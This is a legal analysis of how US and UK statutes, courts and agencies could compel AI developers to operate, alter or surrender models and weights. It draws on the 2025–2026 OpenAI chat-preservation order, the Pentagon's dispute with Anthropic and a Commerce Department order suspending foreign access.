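These grounds for refusal are only defaults, because the Commerce Department can direct a company to accept the order anyway. The company would then have to argue from the statute itself, and the Act's history would help. In 1950 the Act also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953. A demand for the weights comes close to requisition, because the government would get a permanent copy of the developer's most valuable asset instead of the service it produces. The government could answer that it would pay for the copy and leave the developer the original. That is a fair reply for most goods, but much of the value of private weights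 comes from nobody else having them.

| Demand under Title I | Kind of order | The government's position |
|---|---|---|
| Answer government requests first | Operate | Strong, and close to routine |
| Provide the model without contractual limits on its use | Operate | Disputed, but perhaps slightly favorable |
| Hand over readable weights | Surrender | Untested, and weaker if the developer has never sold them |
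| Retrain the model to refuse less | Create | Weak |
| Write and approve an image that exports the weights | Create | Weak |
| Keep a spare key to future models | Preserve access | Weak, because Title I directs production and says nothing about locks |

### The same model on different terms

The dispute over contractual limits depends on whether Claude without those limits is the same product. The government can argue that it wants the same weights and capabilities, only on different terms of sale. The regulations normally let a company turn away a buyer who won't accept its usual terms, but again the Commerce Department can direct otherwise, and the allocation power expressly covers conditions.

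Anthropic can reply that its limits are part of the service and that it doesn't offer Claude to anyone without them. Rozenshtein thinks that neither argument clearly wins, but that the breadth of the allocation power favors the government. This seems right, because a company whose limits appear in a contract, separate from the model, will find it hard to show that removing them creates a new product.

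Retraining looks much more like a new product. The government does have a textual argument, because the Act's definition of services includes developing a critical technology item. It could also point out that Anthropic has already made Claude Gov, which refuses fewer requests. But Anthropic made that version by choice, and agreeing to one change doesn't mean it has offered to make every other change.

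Software that exports the weights would be a new product too. If a university already checks and approves software images for the developer, the government might argue that approving this software is part of the same service, so the university can't refuse an order to do it. The argument is clever but strained, because the university's service is to refuse images that break the rules.

However, keyholders would have one less reason to resist, because the Act protects anyone who obeys an order under it from having to pay damages for doing so. This would presumably cover a university that broke its agreement with the developer. The protection is one of the few provisions with no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

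### Is the government's footing stronger than the FBI's in 2016?

Rozenshtein argues that the Defense Production Act is a stronger basis for such an order than the All Writs Act, which prosecutors relied on in the iPhone cases. The All Writs Act fills gaps in court procedure and gives nobody a general power to make companies produce things. The Defense Production Act explicitly grants that power. The government would not need a warrant, a criminal case or a judge's approval before issuing the order.

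This advantage is large when the government wants a developer to run an existing model, but smaller when it wants the developer to build something. Rozenshtein thinks courts might hesitate to make a company create a product fundamentally at odds with its own, even under a statute that grants real power, and he cites Orenstein's ruling for Apple as a guide.

Because willful refusal is a crime, a developer that wanted to fight the order would probably obey under protest and ask a court to suspend it within days. The maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine, which would not worry a large developer, and a year in prison, which might worry its executives.

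Obeying under protest works much better when the order is to run the model than when it is to surrender the weights. A developer can stop running the model if a court cancels the order, but by then the government may already have copied any weights it received. A developer would therefore want a ruling before it delivered anything, and a lock that took several institutions some days to open could give a judge time to act.

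The lock might also give the developer a defense. Under the regulations, a company must not accept a priority order it can't fill by the delivery date. A developer that can't produce readable weights could use that rule against a demand for them, but not against a demand for answers from a model it serves to millions of people.

The Act can be useful to officials even if they never invoke it because, as Baker observes, the possibility of an order is sometimes enough to get agreement. Uncertainty about what courts would allow is itself a disadvantage for a developer negotiating with the Pentagon.

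### Did Congress renew the Act?

Most of the Defense Production Act, including Title I, will apparently expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and in November Congress revived it until January 30, 2026. The annual defense law then extended it to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

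The next extension came in a stopgap spending bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft dated August 2, included a clause moving the expiry date to December 11. The Congressional Record's *Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027* shows that the text the House received still had a division of that name. President Trump signed the bill on September 2, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* reported that the administration was still using the Act in October, when it announced funding for gasoline and diesel production. It probably could not have done so if the funding powers had expired three weeks earlier.

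Lawmakers were still discussing another stopgap on November 24, according to *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding* (Rosenberg, 2026). If they let the Act lapse again, a developer would gain some protection from new orders but perhaps none from existing ones. During the 2025 lapse, the law firm Haynes Boone advised that agencies could not issue new priority-rated contracts but could arguably still place orders under rated contracts they had already signed. A developer with a long-term rated contract might therefore still have to fill the government's orders first.

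A longer renewal might narrow Title I. The DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026, would extend the law to September 2031 but let the president use the priority powers only in response to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June would also limit control of a material's general distribution in the civilian market to one year, extendable by up to 180 days.

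The emergency requirement would help developers less than it appears to, because presidents declare national emergencies on their own authority and dozens are usually in force at once.

### Is a chatbot provider a telecommunications operator?

A British technical capability notice can apply to an AI developer only if the developer counts as a telecommunications operator, a term that includes companies storing people's communications. The 2016 Act also counts signals between a person and a thing as communications. A chatbot user sends a question over the internet and receives an answer that the provider creates and usually stores, so the provider is probably an operator.

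The government has the better argument on whether a chatbot developer counts as an operator, although no published ruling appears to have tested it. The code of practice lists cloud services as operators, and chatbots store much of what their users write and upload. A developer could object that the code treats an online marketplace as an operator insofar as it lets users message each other. This suggests that a company doesn't become an operator just by exchanging messages with its own customers, and a chatbot's users exchange messages only with the company's machine.

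### Could a British notice cover weights?

An interception warrant covers communications, so a notice supporting such warrants could require a developer to be able to hand over a user's chats. The weights would be hard to classify as a communication because the developer never sends them to the user.

The wording on encryption is less reassuring for a developer because it covers protection that an operator has applied to "any communications or data," and an encrypted weights file is data. A hacking warrant can also seek information other than communications. Officials could therefore try to get a hacking warrant for the weights and use a notice to require the developer to be able to help. This would be a strange use of a surveillance law, and a Judicial Commissioner might well find it disproportionate. Britain also can't enforce notices about hacking against foreign companies. Google DeepMind,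 which has its headquarters in London, could rely on that limit less than Anthropic or OpenAI could.

A notice about chats is more likely, and it could defeat the lock indirectly. If chats were readable only inside sealed hardware, the minister might require the developer to be able to record them, which it could do most easily by keeping sole control of the software image. That control would also let the developer export the weights. The developer could avoid this by recording chats on ordinary servers before they reach the sealed hardware, but its customers would lose some privacy.

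Another power in the 2016 Act comes closer to an order to operate. With a Judicial Commissioner's approval, the minister can give an operator in the UK a national security notice, which may require it to provide services or facilities that help an intelligence agency do its work. Officials can't use this notice mainly to do something for which the Act requires a warrant. That restriction would not seem to cover asking a developer to run its model on data that an agency already has.

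### What the bills before Congress would add

Members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI by December 4, 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who would test the models | Power over release |
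|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | A developer would need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |

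The SAFE AI Act would give officials the closest access. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before it released them. The bill's three sponsors released an outline on November 19, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and have since published a discussion draft.

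Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July as a set of uniform national rules on audits, incident reports and transparency, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Hashim and colleagues note that a revised version from Democrat Lori Trahan no longer overrides stronger state laws.

None of the three appears to forbid a developer from locking itself out of its weights, or to require it to give the government a copy. An evaluator can still test a locked model by sending it questions. A developer could also obey an order to halt the model by switching off the servers, without opening the weights.

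Conflicts could still arise because some tests involve retraining a model or examining its internal calculations, and a locked developer would need its keyholders' approval to allow them. A regulator might decide that a model it can't test this way doesn't meet its safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight." Officials could read that phrase as requiring a developer to be able to change its own model quickly. The same bill would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, giving them a financial reason to want that ability.

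Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, so a developer that wanted to install a lock would have some time to ask how the regulator would treat it.

### Are model weights speech?

Whichever US statute the government used, a developer could argue, as Apple did in 2016, that the order violated the First Amendment. Weights, like the code in Apple's case, are instructions that a computer follows. They also reflect the developer's many choices about what the model should say and refuse to say, so on this view training a model is similar to editing a magazine.

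The opposing argument is that storing a few trillion numbers that no person can read isn't expression. A computer set those numbers during training, and people value them for what they make a machine do. Even the developer can't fully predict what the model will write. Vagle considers the question unresolved, but argues that any system for licensing weights should still include First Amendment protections. Such a system would restrict who may share weights, which raises a different problem from forcing a developer to hand them over.

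The Supreme Court's closest guidance is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned social media companies' decisions about what to show their users. Either side could cite the case, because the Court recognized that some of this algorithmic sorting is protected expression but, according to Rozenshtein, several justices doubted how far that principle extends.

The argument's strength depends on the order. It is weak against an order to surrender weights, because courts make people hand over letters and manuscripts as evidence without treating this as forced speech. The developer would not have to say anything, and nobody would think it had endorsed the government's plans.

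The speech argument is somewhat stronger against an order to run the model without limits on its use. Anthropic could say that the model's answers are the company's own speech, and that it refuses to produce them for autonomous weapons. The government could reply, as it did to Apple, that it cares about what the system does, not about the company's opinions. Much of what the military wants from a model, such as sorting images or checking code, would look to a judge like ordinary work rather than speech.

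Forced retraining raises the most serious objection. If Claude's refusals express Anthropic's values, an order to remove them would force Anthropic to build a model that expresses values the company rejects. The government would call refusals a safety feature, like the delay between passcode guesses on an iPhone. A developer that has published the principles it trains its model to follow, as Anthropic has in Claude's constitution, could cite them as evidence that it meant the training to express something.

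## How did AI developers respond to government and court orders in 2025 and 2026?

American judges and officials have started giving orders to AI developers, but no publicly known order has demanded model weights. In 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep chats that its users had deleted, and OpenAI obeyed while it appealed. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to drop its limits on military use of Claude, and Anthropic refused. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners from its two newest models, and Anthropic obeyed by switching the models off for everyone.

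### The chats OpenAI had to keep

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, arguing that ChatGPT's answers copy their articles. OpenAI's stored records of those answers, called output logs, could show how often this happens. But OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, and in January 2025 the publishers complained that it was erasing evidence.

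Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything. She asked whether it could set the deleted chats aside or make them anonymous, and told its lawyers to explain "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not." The lawyers cited users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. In May the publishers asked again, and OpenAI still had not said whether it would save the chats without an order. On May 13 Wang issued an order, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), requiring OpenAI to preserve and segregate all the output logs it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

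Wang relied on a court's ordinary power to protect evidence in a lawsuit, so she needed no surveillance statute. Because the order was public, OpenAI could tell its customers about it, and did so in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most business customers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models, but not the Enterprise and Edu plans.

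The order also left out business customers with a "Zero Data Retention" agreement, because OpenAI never stores what they send or receive. Like Signal, OpenAI had no message content from these customers to hand over, and Wang's order to stop deleting records did not require it to start creating them.

Two days after the order, OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider. It argued that the deleted chats were unlikely to add anything to the tens of billions it had kept, and that saving them would violate its users' privacy. Wang answered with the example of someone who uses ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit, and asks OpenAI to delete the evidence. If users did this, the deleted chats might contain more copying than the rest. She also noted that OpenAI had finally answered her January question by saying it was taking steps to comply despite "many practical and engineering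 challenges." A company that has begun to comply can still object to the burden, but it can hardly claim that compliance is impossible.

At a hearing on May 27, Wang said the order was "not forever," according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). A month later the district judge, Sidney Stein, refused to overturn the order. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that he thought it was permissible to infer that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright. Meanwhile, OpenAI stored the chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

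OpenAI and the publishers eventually agreed to end OpenAI's preservation duty. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended it as of September 26, about four and a half months after it began. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except chats from Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. It also had to keep saving new chats from accounts linked to websites the publishers had named.

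Wang later ordered OpenAI to surrender a sample of 20 million anonymized chat logs to the publishers, and refused to reconsider that order too, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*. OpenAI's customers had good reason to worry about the first order, even though it didn't require OpenAI to disclose anything, because a court that has made a company keep its records can later order the company to produce them.

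### Why this was not an order to preserve access

Wang's order went further than a preservation request under the U.S. Code, which covers only existing records, because it also covered future chats. But it did not change who could read the chats, since OpenAI could already read every chat it stored.

Wang's two-page order left OpenAI free to introduce encryption that the company could not open, which an order to preserve access might have forbidden. OpenAI could also have moved more customers to a service without logs, although Wang might have treated a sudden switch as an attempt to evade the order.

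A similar order could still interfere with a lock on model weights. Publishers might argue that the weights are evidence, because a model may have memorized their articles. The five-keyholder arrangement requires a developer to destroy its readable copies, but a developer facing such a lawsuit could not safely do so. It would have to ask the court's permission or keep a readable copy until the case ended, which could take years. While that copy existed, the developer could not truthfully tell any other court that it was unable to read the weights.

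### Three days to accept "all lawful uses"

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024 under terms that barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025 it told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not yet be trusted with autonomous killing, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

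Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and stop the Pentagon, its contractors and other agencies from working with it. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

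Anthropic had few technical options because its partners ran the Pentagon's copies of Claude Gov on their own platforms. Once a model was installed there, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or see what officials asked it. Claude Gov did score requests for risk, but the scores never reached Anthropic, and the scoring could not block requests. The two limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic would probably not have known if the Pentagon had broken them.

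The Pentagon was demanding permission rather than access, because Anthropic's model was already running where the Pentagon needed it. Locking the weights would therefore have made no difference.

Anthropic refused on February 26. Amodei wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide Claude on those terms. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

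At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that depended on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred any company that does business with the military from doing business with Anthropic. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

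The two announcements also contained something close to an order to operate. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic "will continue to provide" its services for up to six months, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was not helpful during that time. Anthropic had already offered to help with the transition, so nobody had to test whether a social media post could compel the company to do so.

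The Pentagon does not appear to have carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, and it had less reason to after OpenAI signed. Hegseth had also told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. A developer could quote that remark in court to dispute any claim that the government needed its model in particular.

Anthropic estimated that the measures that followed its refusal, if they stood, would cost it between half and all of its defense-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers asked the company what the label meant for them.

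### One company, two labels

The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic on March 3 under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. One statute is a defense procurement law, section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which sends disputes directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

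Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on August 27. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other label while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the financial risk to one company against interfering in how the military obtains AI during a war. The court upheld the label 2–1 on September 25.

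| | Section 3252 | The 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Was the label retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes, because it could respond afterwards |
| Did it matter that Anthropic could not alter installed models? | Yes | Not enough, because it trains the next version |
| Result | Set aside | Upheld |

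The difference between the statutes explains some of the disagreement between the courts. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the opinion by the news site Bot Mutiny. But the courts also disagreed about the Constitution. Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticizing them, while the D.C. Circuit found that they excluded it because it had refused a contract term they considered essential.

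Lin's conclusion fits the evidence better. The Pentagon justified the label in a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had increased. But on March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and said "we are very close here," which would be an odd thing to write to someone he suspected of sabotage. The government's best reply is that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years, but the government took these measures only after he refused the contract.

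### Does it help that Anthropic has no kill switch?

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. The Pentagon had become more suspicious after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the ultimatum expired, Amodei told officials that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

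Anthropic responded to the memo by arguing that it had no back door or remote switch for Claude and could change the model only by training a new one, which the Pentagon would test before installing. The government offered no evidence against these claims, and Lin treated them as undisputed. She wrote that the government had backed away from its main reason for the label.

The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic might be unable to interfere with a copy of Claude it had already delivered, but did not think this settled the matter. Anthropic still shapes each new version in training, and the judges wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." Apple's position had the same weakness in 2016, because it could still sign new software for Farook's phone.

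The ruling also depends on the 2018 Act's definition of a supply chain risk, which covers someone who might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," and took "manipulate" to mean little more than skillful control, with no bad motive needed.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the verbs before it and thought Congress meant secret sabotage, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions." CCIA, a trade group that backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority's reading treats ordinary license terms as security threats. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that the court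 should not have relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different meaning.

Henderson seems to have the better argument. Almost any supplier that enforces a license can "deny" the customer some use of its product, and Congress is unlikely to have considered all such suppliers security risks. In the majority's favor, Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs.

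If the majority's reading survives, the Pentagon could exclude a developer for using outside keyholders. For example, if a foundation in Zurich could stop a new version of the model from running, or let the key service lapse at the end of the month, the Pentagon could say that the foundation has the power to deny it the model. The developer would then have to choose between the lock and its military customers, even if no official ordered anyone to open the lock.

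Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The label under the 2018 Act stays in force while the request is pending. Neither case could make the Pentagon buy Claude, and even Lin's March injunction left it free to choose another supplier.

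The government kept working with Anthropic after labeling the company a risk. By April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws.

### Ninety minutes to cut off foreign users

In June 2026 the government gave Anthropic almost the opposite kind of order. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public and was offering Mythos 5, which has the same weights but less blocking, only to selected organizations. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about both models. Anthropic says the letter required it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer says the company had 90 minutes to comply.

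The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a partner trusted by both sides had shown that Fable 5's safeguards could fail in a way that could help someone build a cyberweapon. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it had refused. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts, and Rozenshtein considers the facts unclear.

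Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign nationals. It could have blocked connections from abroad, but that would have cut off Americans who were traveling and left foreign nationals in the United States with access. It could not check millions of passports in 90 minutes, so within hours it had switched off both models for everyone.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted users. On June 30, 18 days after the letter, it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access around the world. In the meantime, Anthropic had changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer presumes this was an attempt to comply with the order. If so, Anthropic could probably obey a similar order in future without cutting off all users.

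Anthropic did not sue, although it was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts. HSF Kramer suggests that cooperating may get faster results than litigation, and the timing supports this, since the Pentagon dispute is now in its tenth month. But the comparison slightly overstates the benefit of cooperating. In June both sides wanted a quick settlement because a long ban on a leading model could have damaged confidence in the whole American AI industry. The government had less reason to settle in February, when it had another supplier ready.

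### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department did not publish its legal reasoning. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which control "technology" as well as physical goods. Under these rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The department can also immediately require one company to get a license by sending it an "is informed" letter. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never before to restrict an AI model.

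Whether the export rules apply depends on what Anthropic was supposedly exporting. Weights are the easiest case for applying them, because they are plainly technology. The Biden administration put weights on the list of controlled exports, although Trump rescinded that rule. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees, and it could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

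The government could argue instead that the model's answers are themselves exports. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. An answer that explains how to build such a tool might well qualify. Answers on unrelated subjects would not, so this theory justifies blocking only the dangerous ones. To defend a complete ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which was the point on which it and Anthropic disagreed.

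The broadest and weakest theory is that merely using the model from abroad is an export. The order, as Anthropic described it, seems to depend on this theory. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to remote access. Rozenshtein infers that members thought existing law fell short, though courts are wary of such inferences.

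No court has ruled on the order. Legion, a legal technology company, sued the government because its Canadian teams had lost access. The government has lifted the order, so it may well argue that the case is moot.

If model weights are controlled technology, officials might argue that a developer needs a license to send shares of the key to keyholders in Zurich and Oslo. Export law could therefore forbid a developer from using foreign keyholders to put its weights beyond the reach of an American order.

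### Anthropic's shutdown and Apple's withdrawal

Anthropic's shutdown of its models resembles Apple's withdrawal of Advanced Data Protection from Britain, because each company took a product away from more people than the government was reportedly concerned about. Apple could limit its withdrawal to one country. Anthropic would have had to separate users by citizenship, which it had never recorded, so Americans lost access to the models too.

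The UK reportedly demanded access to data, while the US restricted access to a model, so withdrawing a service had different effects. Apple's withdrawal left the UK's worldwide demand largely unmet, whereas Anthropic fully met the US demand by switching off its models. A company can't resist an order to stop offering a model by threatening to shut it down, although a shutdown that also hurts American customers puts some pressure on officials to settle.

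A lock on the weights is no help here either, because the developer can turn off its servers without any keyholder.

The procedures also differed greatly, since a British notice requires consultation and a judge's approval, while the Commerce Department needed only a letter. Days earlier, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but with outside assessment and protection against arbitrary decisions, neither of which the letter gave Anthropic.

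The government can also get much of what it wants by asking. An executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary system under which developers let officials examine powerful models for up to 30 days before release. Later that month, according to press reports that HSF Kramer cites, the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with approved organizations. OpenAI, which had just seen what could happen to a competitor, reportedly agreed.

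### The demand that nobody has made

None of the three episodes involved a formal order to hand over or unlock model weights. No such order appears to have become public by early December 2026, but one could exist under a gag order like the one that hid the surrender of Lavabit's keys for months.

In each episode, officials or litigants could get what they wanted without the weights. The publishers wanted evidence of copying, which was in the chats. The Pentagon already had Claude running on its partners' systems and wanted different contract terms. The Commerce Department wanted fewer people to use the models, and a readable copy of the weights would not have achieved that.

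Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act came closest to a demand for a copy of a model, but he threatened to make Anthropic provide Claude without its contractual limits, not to take a copy. Even that demand would probably have led to the first court ruling on what the Act lets the government require of an AI company. The Pentagon instead labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which left the question open.
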